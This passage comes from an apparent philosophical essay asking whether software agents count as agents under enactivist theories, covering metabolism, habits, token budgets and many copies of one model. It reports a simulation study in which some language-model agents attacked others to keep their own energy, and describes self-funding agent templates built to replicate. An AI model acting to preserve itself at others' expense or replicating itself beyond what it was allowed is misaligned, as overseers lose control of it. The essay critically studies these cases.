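Some of what the agent depends on is outside the repository. When the repaired site requests a payment, a bank's computer responds, and the bank doesn't let customers read the computer's code. Monperrus points out that providers change remote services when they choose. The agent can read every change a colleague has already made, but it can't read her future changes. Hardware is also only partly open to inspection. Software can report a disk's temperature, but a faulty disk may return the wrong data without warning.

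Even facts about the agent's own computer go out of date. Monperrus reran a sample of old commands that didn't need the network, up to eight months after the agents had first used them. The new results were enough to check 109 of the old answers, and 31 no longer held, for instance because somebody had upgraded a tool or a data file had grown.

An agent usually can't read the weights of its own model, because they are on the provider's servers. If the weights are public, they may be on the same disk as the repository, and then the agent can open the file. It will find billions of numbers, with nothing to explain what each one does. Jonas and Kording had a similar problem in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", where they had detailed data on a simulated chip, but standard neuroscience methods didn't adequately explain how it processed information.

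A browser agent can read far less of its environment than a coding agent can. It may have a page's HTML, but the railway's rule about Christmas Day is probably on a server the agent can't read. Whoever sets an agent's permissions can restrict its access further. So for a theory that requires a world the agent can't simply look up, the readability of software environments is at most a contingent difference, and many agents already work in such a world.

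### Difference of kind or degree

Science makes nature partly readable too. Engineers look up the strength of steel in a table, and biologists write genomes as strings of letters. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) expected better molecular tools to give neuroscientists so much data that interpreting it would become harder than obtaining it. His later study with Jonas found that data from a chip was also harder to interpret than to obtain.

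I think software really does differ from the physical world in that its text produces its behaviour. A real cricket ball would fall in the same way if nobody had ever written down an equation, whereas a ball in a video game can fall because of two lines of code. If a programmer changes the gravitational acceleration in that code from 9.8 to 4.9, the ball falls more slowly. This isn't quite unique to software, since changing a bird's genome can change the bird. But the bird can't read its genome, and people can read it as text only with a sequencing machine and some knowledge of how cells use it.

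Source code also needs an equipped reader. On the disk it is a pattern of electric charges or magnetised spots, and it is text only to someone who has permission to open the file, software to decode it and some knowledge of the programming language. In this respect, legibility is like an affordance. It also comes in degrees, from the four-line booking function to a repository that no one person has read in full. Unlike the bodily world, a software environment has a text that produces its behaviour, but none of the five theories described at the beginning requires a world without such a text, so the difference is irrelevant to them.

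The objection keeps some force in a small, closed game. If the game accepts coordinates as a move, an agent that has read how the ball falls can catch it by calculating where it will land and entering those coordinates. A cricketer who knows the equations still has to run to the spot and close her hands at the right moment, and her own body is part of what makes this hard, especially when her legs are tired.

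## Metabolism and having something to lose

A cricketer recovers from tired legs by eating and sleeping, and her body repairs strained muscle. The server that runs a software agent also wears out, but technicians replace its disks and fans whether the agent books trains well or badly. For enactivists, this difference matters more than the agent's slow reactions or limited perception. Their argument is easiest to follow with a much simpler creature, a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

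### From metabolism to norms

Hans Jonas, a philosopher writing about biology in the 1960s, began with the fact that living things constantly exchange their matter with their surroundings. *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, breaks down sugar and uses the energy and the fragments to rebuild itself. While it grows, it uses up and remakes its stock of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, every few seconds. Unlike a pebble, which lasts as long as nothing breaks it, the bacterium must keep rebuilding itself to last. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes Jonas's conclusion about metabolism: "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

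Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made the idea more precise in the 1970s with their theory of autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. For example, a bacterium's reactions make its membrane, and the membrane holds the molecules close enough together to keep reacting.

*Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) describes a computer model of this process that Milan Zeleny built in 1977. In the model, catalysts turn simple units into links, and the links join into a closed chain. Simple units can pass through the chain but catalysts and loose links can't, so loose links stay inside and can mend the chain if it breaks. Maturana and Varela accepted that such a model was autopoietic but not that it was alive, because they held that life requires autopoiesis in physical space.

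Autopoiesis alone doesn't explain why the bacterium prefers more sugar to less. A cell either keeps its organisation or loses it, so two places where it can survive count as equally good. Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to distinguish changes that lead towards the limits of survival from those that lead away, and to act on the difference. The bacterium compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago. It tends to keep swimming straight if the amount is rising and turns sooner if it is falling. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) suggest that such additions may be departures from the original theory, and so consider the label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading.

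Precariousness is what gives the bacterium something to lose. Each of its reactions would run down without the others. A simple equation can illustrate this. Let x be the amount of working machinery in the cell, and suppose that

dx/dt = g·x²/(1 + x²) − d·x.

The first term is production, which needs existing machinery and falls off steeply when there is little of it. Food raises g. The second term is decay. With g = 2.5 and d = 1, the cell settles at x = 2. It recovers from damage that leaves x above 0.5, but below that threshold production can't keep up with decay and the cell declines to nothing. If g falls below 2, the cell declines to nothing however much machinery it has. The cell can't change the equation, but it can raise g by swimming to where there is more sugar.

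Sense-making is based on the fact that things can be good or bad for an organism regardless of what anyone else thinks. Sugar is good for a bacterium, for example, and a poison that dissolves its membrane is bad for it.

The inference from survival to value is less well supported than the biology. Barrett argues that the term "value" became ambiguous in a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela, which attributed purposes to living things. On the older view, a cell's organisation only ruled out whatever would destroy it. Barrett thinks adding adaptivity and agency to the theory clarified the link between self-making and sense-making but didn't remove the ambiguity.

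In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutant *E. coli* still swam towards the sugar galactose even though they couldn't use it. An enactivist could call this a mistake by the mutant's own standards, but the behaviour shows that following a chemical gradient isn't enough to establish a norm. Barandiaran and colleagues choose an example less open to this objection, a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism.

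### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues reviewed definitions of agency from several fields and found that they share the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they derived three conditions that they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do so.
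- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its dealings with the environment.
- Normativity: the system regulates those dealings by norms that its own organisation generates.

Jonas argued that some individuals must distinguish themselves from their surroundings, and he thought that organisms do. People treat a clock as one thing because it is useful to them, so its identity depends on theirs. If their own identity also depended on an observer, that observer would need another, and so on without end.

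Something can meet either of the other two conditions without meeting both. Someone with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor follows no norm of hers, so it isn't an action. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's need, but the cat is the one acting. The bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions.

Interactional asymmetry is the hardest of them to define. One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Another is to measure statistically which side has more influence. However, gravity dominates the fall of someone who dives off a cliff just as much as the fall of someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues instead say that an agent can change the terms of its interaction with the environment:

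dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q.

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. The first two equations describe ordinary coupling, like that between a steam governor and its engine. Q is the set of conditions on the coupling, and p is a part of Q that the agent can alter during some period T. A diver's muscles move her from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. A browser agent does something comparable when it opens another website or decides to wait a minute before looking again.

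The full definition specifies the kind of organisation that could meet the three conditions. An agent must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. The network must also modulate its coupling with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of these processes. The definition includes no reference to molecules or membranes. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary.

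### Applying the conditions to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros applied these three conditions when they denied that language models are agents. The models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry and do not meet the other two. Some of the two authors' evidence applies only to a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but some also applies to an agent that works for weeks.

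| Evidence against agency | Bare chatbot | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Processing leaves no trace in the system | True, apart from the conversation | True of the weights in most systems, but not of saved notes |
| The system acts only when prompted | True | Partly true: its own output or a timer can start the next step |
| It misses its own errors unless asked | Often true of older models | Less true when it runs tests and reads the results |
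| Other people chose the measure of error used in training | True | True |
| Its existence doesn't depend on what it does | True | Usually true |

On individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros first ask what would count as the system. It could be the input, the operations that transform the input, or the hardware, which runs in the same way whatever it is computing. An agent with a harness is a slightly better candidate. The model writes the notes that the harness puts into its next call, so the parts enable one another, as the definition demands. But they are not precarious, because the notes stay on the disk even if the model never runs again.

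They compare the bare model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions. Leonard's notes restore some of the agency he has lost, and a harness can supply a model with similar notes. If Leonard is an agent and the model with notes isn't, lack of memory can't be the reason the model falls short.

The evidence on normativity is uneven. When a coding agent's repair fails, the agent can find this out by running its tests, without anyone asking, although its training or instructions may be why it ran them. The argument that the model's measure of error came from elsewhere would also count against the bacterium, since natural selection shaped its sugar receptors before it existed. The enactivist can reply that a norm's origin doesn't matter, and that the bacterium's norm holds now because of how the cell keeps itself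 going. This is a good reply, but it makes the case against the model depend almost entirely on precariousness.

Harnesses help most with interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros list five additions that engineers use to turn models into agents: longer memory, planning, evaluation of the model's own output, tools, and interaction with other models. An agent with these can break a booking into steps and change its plan when a train sells out. It still didn't choose the goal of booking a train, but that doesn't set it apart from the bacterium, which didn't choose to need sugar.

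The last row of the table therefore matters most. A harness could shut an agent down when its money ran out, but that wouldn't settle whether a budget can stand in for metabolism. The row's criterion also shouldn't be too strict, because the kitten depends on its mother to live and is still an individual. Its mother supplies warmth and milk, but its own cells use them to build its body.

### What metabolism is supposed to explain

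Writers who agree that metabolism matters disagree about what it explains. Boden asks what counts as life. The shorter version of her paper, published in 1999, distinguishes the same three senses of "metabolism" as the longer one.

In the weakest sense, to metabolise is to depend on energy for one's existence. Every software agent does this, since it stops when its power is cut. In a stronger sense, a creature has its own supply of energy and spends it on behaviour. Elmer and Elsie, two robot "tortoises" that the neurologist Grey Walter built around 1950, would qualify because they moved about the floor on battery power and stopped to recharge. In the strongest sense, which is the one biologists use, an organism also uses energy and matter to make and maintain its own body. The tortoises did not do this.

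Boden uses the 1990s computer game *Creatures* to show that a simulation can model metabolism in detail without having metabolism in the strongest sense. Its small furry animals, called norns, have a model metabolism with 255 kinds of chemical that influence their behaviour. Norns learn which foods to eat, and some players grieved when theirs died. But the game contains no actual glucose, and the norns' bodies are only data in the computer's memory.

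Boden allows that metabolism might stop for a while, as it perhaps does in a frozen spore that later revives. Maturana and Varela don't allow this for autopoiesis, because on their theory a system that stops producing itself has died. On Boden's view, the pauses between an agent's calls to its model wouldn't by themselves show that it wasn't alive. It isn't alive because it doesn't make its own body even while it is running. This leaves open whether something that isn't alive could have a mind.

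Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) connects metabolism to subjective experience. It sets out to explain how life arises from physical processes, cognition from life, and experience from cognition in a metabolising creature. Godfrey-Smith emphasises the scale at which metabolism happens. Over distances of a few millionths of a millimetre, molecules in water jostle and change shape without anything pushing them, and cells exploit this random motion, whereas computer designers usually try to keep it from affecting the result. So two systems could carry out the same broad functions, such as remembering a face, while their small-scale activity differs completely.

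Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith's account fails at all three of its aims, largely because of the nature of metabolism and its division into modules. *Minds, machines, and molecules* accepts Godfrey-Smith's criteria for the sake of argument and argues that some existing molecular machines meet them, which would make those machines candidates for sentience. This argument doesn't make a browser agent on an ordinary server a candidate, but it does show that a theory can exclude today's chips without requiring anything to be alive.

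The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives metabolism a different role in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He sees the brain as an organ that predicts and regulates the condition of the body, including its heartbeat and blood sugar. In his view, moods and emotions are how this regulation feels from the inside, and the need for it extends down to the metabolism of single cells. He thinks consciousness is unlikely in current AI but would become more plausible if machines became more like brains or living things. Seth could therefore deny that a browser agent has experiences because it has no living body to regulate, while Godfrey-Smith could deny it because of how the agent's chips work.

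These claims about consciousness don't settle whether something is an agent. A bacterium is an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, but few people think it feels hungry. Conversely, in Barandiaran and Almendros's example of a nurse caring for a hospital patient, the care serves the patient's needs but isn't his action, even though he may be in great pain throughout. A software agent could meet all three conditions for agency without feeling anything, so showing that it feels nothing wouldn't show that it isn't an agent.

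### Survival as a goal, and robots that can come to harm

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, can treat survival as just another goal. Ma and Narayanan do this, partly in reply to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who holds that rational thought depends on homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's internal state within liveable limits. They broadly accept a 2021 proposal by the AI researcher David Silver and colleagues that maximising a sufficiently complex reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour, but add that the reward must be grounded in real-world utility.

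An account of intelligent behaviour can be right and still leave open whose goal an agent is pursuing. If a user tells an agent to find the most expensive train instead of the cheapest, the same agent will carry on with the new goal. A bacterium that reversed its response to sugar would probably starve, because its existence depends on pursuing its goal.

*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, a 2019 paper by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, proposed building robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that the robots could register damage and other threats to their own condition. The robots would be vulnerable by design, although engineers usually try to make robots sturdy. A robot that had to keep its internal state within limits might have a reason to care what happened to it, and perhaps something equivalent to feelings.

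In a software follow-up, *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. The objects a network classified could change its learning rate, so recognising them correctly helped it regulate its own ability to learn. When the correct labels kept changing, networks with this vulnerability adapted better than ordinary ones, and the advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

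The experiment shows that vulnerability can help a learner, but not that the learner cares. The researchers decided which pictures would help or harm the network, and its weights would have stayed in memory even if it had failed every time. A soft robot would come closer to meeting the enactivists' requirement, because a tear in its skin is real damage. But it would not have metabolism in Boden's strongest sense unless it also made and repaired its skin. Man and Damasio think that regulating a vulnerable body may be enough for something like feeling, so a robot could meet their requirement without being alive.

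### Habits that keep themselves going

People often act against their biological interests. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause, and a smoker harms her lungs. If all norms came from metabolism, the hunger striker would simply be malfunctioning. Enactivists have therefore proposed a second kind of individuality, which consists of habits.

*Sensorimotor Life* (2017), by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran, describes a habit as a pattern of sensing and moving that helps to sustain itself, because performing it strengthens the bodily and neural conditions that make it likely to happen again. Habits also support one another. For example, a smoker may smoke with her coffee, take her breaks where other smokers gather, and come to think of herself as a smoker. A change that is good for her lungs can still threaten this network of habits. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous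 Agency* (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

The equation for the bacterium can also describe a habit, where x is the strength of the habit, g is how much practice strengthens it, and d is how fast it fades without practice. With the same numbers as before, a habit that drops to 0.6 recovers to 2, while one that drops to 0.4 dies out. This version has no molecules, although a living person's habit depends on a brain that needs sugar.

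Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate the resulting norms with their own work. One of them identifies as a philosopher, wants to write something good about language models, and struggles to get the sentences right. A bad sentence falls short of a standard that belongs to a way of life, even though it won't kill anybody. The writer maintains that way of life partly by writing.

Habit-based individuality matters more for software than the functionalist reply does, because it comes from within enactivism. The functionalist treats survival as just another goal, and so has already rejected the enactivist's starting point. An enactivist who accepts habit-based individuality still requires a system to be precarious and to maintain itself, but no longer requires it to make molecules. *Defining Agency* had already listed sensorimotor loops and social habits among the processes that could form an autonomous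 network. It also denied that every agent's norms must trace back to a living organisation.

Suppose a booking agent always opens the calendar before checking fares. If its weights are fixed, doing so today doesn't make it more likely to do so tomorrow. Training gave it a stable tendency, but not a habit that sustains itself. If the agent writes in its notes that the calendar worked, and reads the notes before the next booking, each use can encourage another and so strengthen the pattern. But nothing weakens the pattern, because a note doesn't fade with disuse. In the equation, d is zero, so the habit is in no danger whatever the agent does.

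A programmer could make an agent's habits fade. The harness might delete any note the agent hasn't used for a month, or continued training might slowly overwrite old tendencies. An enactivist could object that this precariousness is artificial, since the programmer can switch the decay off, which nobody can do for a bacterium. But human habits don't all fade at a steady rate either. People who haven't cycled for twenty years can usually still ride a bicycle, so a strict demand for decay would exclude some of the best examples of habit.

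*Defining Agency* offers enactivists a better objection by cautioning that a subsystem counts as an external constraint if it regulates the rest by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole. So if a harness preserved an agent's habits by following a programmer's list of good ones, the norms would be the programmer's. The case would be different if old notes faded and a habit survived only by leading the agent to use it again. The programmer would then have set the conditions, as a pond does for a bacterium, without deciding which habits should survive.

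Two or three notes that keep each other in use would make up only a very small way of life. For a fuller one, an agent would need a large network of habits, some dependent on others, and would have to steer towards situations that kept the network going. The habits would also have to involve sensing and moving in some sense, and an agent that only exchanges text does little of either. The habit-based account treats these differences as contingent, because programmers could build agents that did more of these things, but the difference is one of principle under a theory that requires an organism to make its own body from matter and energy.

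Even an agent with such a network of habits might feel nothing. On Seth's view, its habits wouldn't give it a living body to regulate, and on Godfrey-Smith's, they would still run on the wrong kind of small-scale activity. The agent could have norms of its own under the habit-based account, but that account doesn't imply that breaking them would hurt.

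## Token budgets, compute costs and context limits as substitutes for metabolism

An agent's habits would fade only if a programmer specially built it that way, but ordinary agents already run short of resources. An agent comparing train fares uses up the tokens or money its user has allowed and fills its context window with the pages it reads, while the server running it uses electricity. Each of these shortages might play the same role for the agent as a shortage of sugar plays for a bacterium.

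### What runs out, and who replaces it

When a budget runs out, the agent loses permission to keep using the model. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that shows a model a running count of the tokens it has left for a task. The budget is only advisory, so the model may exceed it to finish an action. If the user then writes "Continue.", a new budget starts, although the count currently still includes earlier text that remains in the context. Docker's software for running agents enforces a maximum cost, but only for one session. Restarting the server resets the counters even if the agent resumes an old conversation. In both cases, a person can restore the budget without changing the model.

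Electricity and hardware are closer to what a body uses, but the data centre's operator pays for the power and replaces worn parts. A power cut wipes the server's working memory, but the weights and saved files remain on disk. The agent usually can't tell how much power it is using, and it has no energy store of its own. Boden compares an organism without stored energy to a computer model that relies on the plug in the wall, since both are vulnerable when the supply fails. Waiting also costs little for an agent, whereas even a hibernating animal has to keep using some energy. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge of $0.08 an hour for running an agent session on the company's servers, with no charge for idle time, such as waiting for the user.

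A context window is limited by space rather than energy. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the model's own output also counts toward the limit, and accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. If the input is too long, the server rejects it, and if the model reaches the limit while writing, it stops. A harness can avoid this by having the model summarise the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic version that starts by default when the input passes 150,000 tokens. The model writes down the state of the task, the next steps and what it has learned, and the software then drops the older text from the input.

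Summarising an agent's context is more like getting rid of waste than like eating. Boden notes that metabolism very likely produces waste, which an organism must neutralise or excrete. But a summary can also leave out something the agent needs, such as the user's remark that she feels sick if she travels facing backwards.

### The price of a long task

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to plan a rail journey across Europe, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to its record. Since the model retains nothing between calls, it has to read the whole record every time: 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last. If there are n steps and each adds a tokens, the total is

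a(1 + 2 + … + n) = a·n(n + 1)/2.

This comes to 10.1 million tokens, about fifty times the length of the final record. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple it.

Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. It can also cache text that the model has already processed, charging $5 per million tokens to store the text and $0.20 per million to reuse it.

| | Tokens (millions) | Price per million | Cost |
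|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching | 10.1 | $4.00 | $40.40 |
| With caching: reused text | 9.9 | $0.20 | $1.98 |
| With caching: new text | 0.2 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| With caching: total | 10.1 | – | $2.98 |

If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, its output adds $1.00 with or without caching. The cheaper kind of cache lasts only five minutes. If the agent waits longer than that between steps, perhaps for the user to answer a question, the server has to store the whole record again each time, and the input costs $50.50, more than it would without caching. A cache that lasts an hour costs more to fill but would bring the input total to $3.58.

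These costs depend on a company's decisions as well as on the agent. At OpenAI's short-context prices, the same 100 steps without caching would cost $101 with GPT-6 Astra and $1.01 with GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI could change either price overnight without changing the agent, whereas a bacterium's energy needs depend on its own chemistry.

An agent that watches only its task budget will also misjudge its costs. The budget counts each token once, so it falls by 2,000 at every step. But without caching, the first step costs less than a cent and the hundredth costs 80 cents. Summarising the record slows this rise. If the harness replaced the record after 75 steps with a 4,000-token summary, the last 25 steps would read 0.75 million tokens instead of 4.4 million, not counting the tokens used to produce the summary.

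### Three tests drawn from the bacterium

A bacterium keeps rebuilding the machinery that steers it towards sugar and loses that machinery when the sugar runs out, so a shortage is bad for the cell itself. This suggests three tests for a substitute:

- Does exhaustion destroy the organisation that does the regulating?
- Does the agent's activity rebuild that organisation?
- Does the shortage itself set the norm, or do instructions and training set it?

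A spent budget destroys nothing. Let m be the money left and w the model's weights. While the agent runs on fixed weights,

dm/dt = r − c and dw/dt = 0,

where r is the rate at which money comes in and c the rate at which the agent spends it. When m reaches zero, the harness stops calling the model, but w stays as it was. In the earlier equation for the bacterium, the machinery itself decays. If food disappears completely, the amount of machinery falls from 2 to 0.5 in ln 4, or about 1.4, units of time, and after that it is too late to save the cell by restoring the food to its old level. An agent that stops for lack of money at step 50 can take step 51 a year later if somebody pays, provided that the harness has kept its record and the company still offers the model.

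A defender of budgets could compare the halted agent to a hibernating animal or a dormant spore, and on Boden's view a pause alone doesn't disqualify it. But a starving cell has to build its spore, which takes the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* several hours, and a cell that starts too late dies. An agent near the end of its task budget can similarly summarise its findings, which is one of the uses Anthropic gives for the countdown. The summary saves the agent's progress on the task, but the weights survive whether or not the agent writes one.

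A bacterium starves if it does nothing, but an idle agent uses no tokens and adds nothing to its context window. An agent whose only aim was to preserve its budget would therefore do best to stop working.

Of the three candidates, the context window is the most like a bacterium rebuilding itself. The model writes a summary that helps guide its next steps, so if the record is part of the organisation that regulates the agent, the agent partly rebuilds that organisation from its own output. It can also lose information this way. If each summary had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a given fact, the fact would have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five rounds. Still, a full window doesn't destroy the record, because the harness can keep the old text on disk. Electricity is no better a substitute for metabolism than a budget is, because technicians, rather than the agent, repair the server.

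### Showing an agent what it has left

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents behave when they can see their budget. The agents searched the web to answer difficult questions. Each agent could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages, and its run ended when it gave an answer or used up either allowance. The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, which after every tool call showed the agent what it had used and what remained. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, though only by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

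They also varied the allowance for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last three columns give averages per question.

| Tracker | Allowance per tool | Correct (%) | Searches | Pages opened | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 |
| No | 30 | 10.5 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 |
| No | 100 | 12.6 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8 | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 |

Without the tracker, raising the allowance from 30 to 100 hardly changed how much the agent searched. According to Liu and colleagues, it stopped early because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. With an allowance of 10, the agent that could see its remaining allowance used more of it than the one that couldn't, and answered more questions correctly.

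An animal that noticed its food running low might well save what was left. The agent had no use for unspent searches once its run was over, and the tracker came with advice on using tools at different budget levels and a reminder to "Make the best use of the available resources." The agent roughly did so. Because it received the numbers and the advice together, these results don't show what effect the numbers would have had alone. But a programmer could just as easily have asked the agent to leave as many searches unused as possible, and the right response to the same balance would then have been the opposite.

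### Survival in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) simulated agents that died when they ran out of energy. Language models controlled the agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of a society competing for food. An agent used 1 unit of energy when it stayed still and 2 when it moved, and it gained 50 when it reached a food source. When an agent died, the program removed it from the grid. Masumori and Ikegami didn't instruct the agents to survive, but they did tell them that agents die without energy and that an agent could "attack and kill" others to take theirs.

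In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half of theirs. One attacker produced the message "I am forced to attack due to my low energy." The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's rate of attack fell to 16.7 per cent. They take this to suggest that its earlier attacks reflected genuine survival instincts. It is at least as plausible that the drop suggests the opposite, because only the description had changed and the energy rules had not. A bacterium short of sugar behaves the same way however anyone describes its situation. The sample was also tiny, apparently six trials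 for each version, since all the percentages are multiples of one sixth. On that count, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. If the added sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

As a defender could point out, people also behave differently when they think they are playing a game, but a person in a famine starves whatever she believes. In the simulation, only a number and a short record depend on the agent's energy, and its model's weights are the same after its death as before.

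In another test, the agents were told to collect treasure to the north. When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini always complied. When the path crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent for GPT-4o and three smaller models, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. The three models that always complied on the poisoned path got only about half as far as on the safe one, perhaps because the poison killed them. An agent that turned back may have judged the task impossible, since a dead agent can't collect treasure, rather than valued its own life.

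Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to training. People who write about food, danger and conflict usually assume that staying alive matters, and a model that learns to predict their writing learns to reason in the same way. The polite "No hard feelings" fits this explanation. The researchers found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack", but they kept the words "energy" and "die". A more informative experiment would replace those too, leaving only a number that goes down and a neutral rule about what happens at zero. If models still protected the number, the vocabulary of survival couldn't be the whole explanation.

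### An agent that pays for its own hosting

The hardest case for a critic is an agent that must earn the money for its own hosting or be deleted by its software. People have already built agents along these lines. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes Conway's Automaton, a free template for an agent with a digital wallet. The software regularly checks the wallet's balance, conserves money when it is low, and stops the agent at zero. A copy of the project's code repository, *Automaton*, advertises an AI that can "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve".

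A platform called build or die let people start AI agents with real money. Each agent had a computer, a web address, an email account and a wallet, and every call to its model cost it money, according to the platform's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*. The platform's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* adds that agents could earn some back by offering services that people or other agents paid to use. The maker's announcement on Product Hunt, *build or die*, reports more than 20 agents launched and 13 dead, but these figures have not been independently confirmed. One agent spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. The platform's first season is now offline.

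An agent that pays rent for its compute can't preserve its balance by staying idle, because the rent is due whether or not it works. It therefore resembles a bacterium, which uses energy even at rest, more closely than an agent with a token budget does. But stopping a run when the balance reaches zero still destroys nothing, so a designer who wanted real stakes would have to do more than charge rent.

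| What happens at zero | Does this destroy the organisation? | Does the agent's activity rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|
| The run stops | No | No |
| The harness deletes the agent's notes and programs, but the model's provider keeps the weights | Partly | Partly, since the agent wrote the notes |
| The harness deletes the only copy of the agent's own weights | Yes, on command | Only if the agent retrains itself |
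| The only copy of the weights fades from memory without power | Yes, by decay | Only if the agent retrains itself |

An enactivist could object that deletion on command is more like an execution than starvation, because the weights would have lasted if the harness had not deleted them. The design in the last row avoids this objection. Ordinary working memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to restore it many times a second. If the only copy of an agent's weights were in such memory and the agent's earnings paid for the power, the weights would decay when it could no longer pay.

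Even then, circuits that other people built would restore the charges, whereas a kitten that depends on its mother still builds its own body. The agent could do more to build itself by spending some of its income to retrain its weights, so that what it did last month changed how it acts now.

These details determine whether the shortage would set the norm. In Automaton, conserving money at a low balance is a rule in the software, much like a thermostat's setting. But if the only copy of an agent's weights would degrade without funds, a low balance threatens the weights that produce its decisions, much as low sugar is bad for a bacterium, even if nobody has programmed the agent to conserve money. If agents that earned more also made more copies of themselves, with small changes, selection might produce thrifty agents without a programmer's rule.

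On the habit-based account, an agent of this kind could come close to having norms of its own, so the lack of them in today's agents is a contingent difference. A theory that requires metabolism in the biologist's sense would still exclude such an agent. Boden argues that neither electricity from a plug or battery nor notional "parcels" of computer power can adequately model metabolism. A self-funding agent also still pays somebody else to maintain its hardware.

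## Many copies and no single located body

The hardware an agent depends on rarely works for that agent alone. A server comparing train fares for one customer may be drafting a letter for another at the same moment, using the same weights. A bacterium has one body in one place, so it is clear which bacterium is short of sugar. With a software agent, it can be hard to say which thing is the agent, how many agents there are, and where any of them is.

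### How one set of weights serves many sessions

A session is one continuing conversation or task with its own record. A provider loads the weights into the memory of a group of graphics chips, and the server uses them to produce the next token for a batch of sessions at once. Early systems finished a whole batch before accepting new sessions. According to *LLMRunner* (2026), a system called Orca introduced the current method, which lets sessions join or leave the batch between tokens.

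The sessions don't mix, because each has its own cache. For every token, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to look up that token later. *HBF Sucks?* (2026) gives the size of one session's cache in bytes as

B = 2·N·L·H·D·b,

where N is the number of tokens, L the number of layers in the model, H the number of key-value heads in each layer, D the length of each key or value, and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because the server stores both keys and values. *SAGA* (2026) works this out for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, 8 such heads and vectors of length 128. A record of about 32,000 tokens takes 10.7 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number. The weights take about 140, so three such sessions need about 172 gigabytes if they share the weights and about 452 if each has its own copy.

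If several sessions begin with the same standing instructions, the server can even keep a single cache of that part for all of them.

A session can also move between machines. *Vesta* (2026) describes a scheduler that sends each request to one of many servers, all running the same model. In the *Llumnix* (2024) system, a session can change machines mid-reply. The old machine copies the cache to the new one while it continues writing, which works because the cache only grows at the end and its earlier parts never change. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) proposes sending the text instead, usually tens or hundreds of kilobytes, and having the new machine recompute the cache. Recomputing 1,000 tokens takes about as long as writing 100 new ones. The user may notice a short pause but sees no other sign of the move.

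### Counting the agents in one example

Suppose a user planning a weekend in Leeds starts three sessions on Monday, all on the same model. Session A looks for trains and session B for hotels. Session C has instructions to play a stingy travel agent who questions every price. All three read and write one notes file. A and B happen to run on the same server and C on another. On Tuesday the user starts session D, which runs on a third server, reads the notes and makes the bookings.

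| Candidate for the agent | Monday | Tuesday | Is Tuesday's agent one of Monday's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 1 | Yes |
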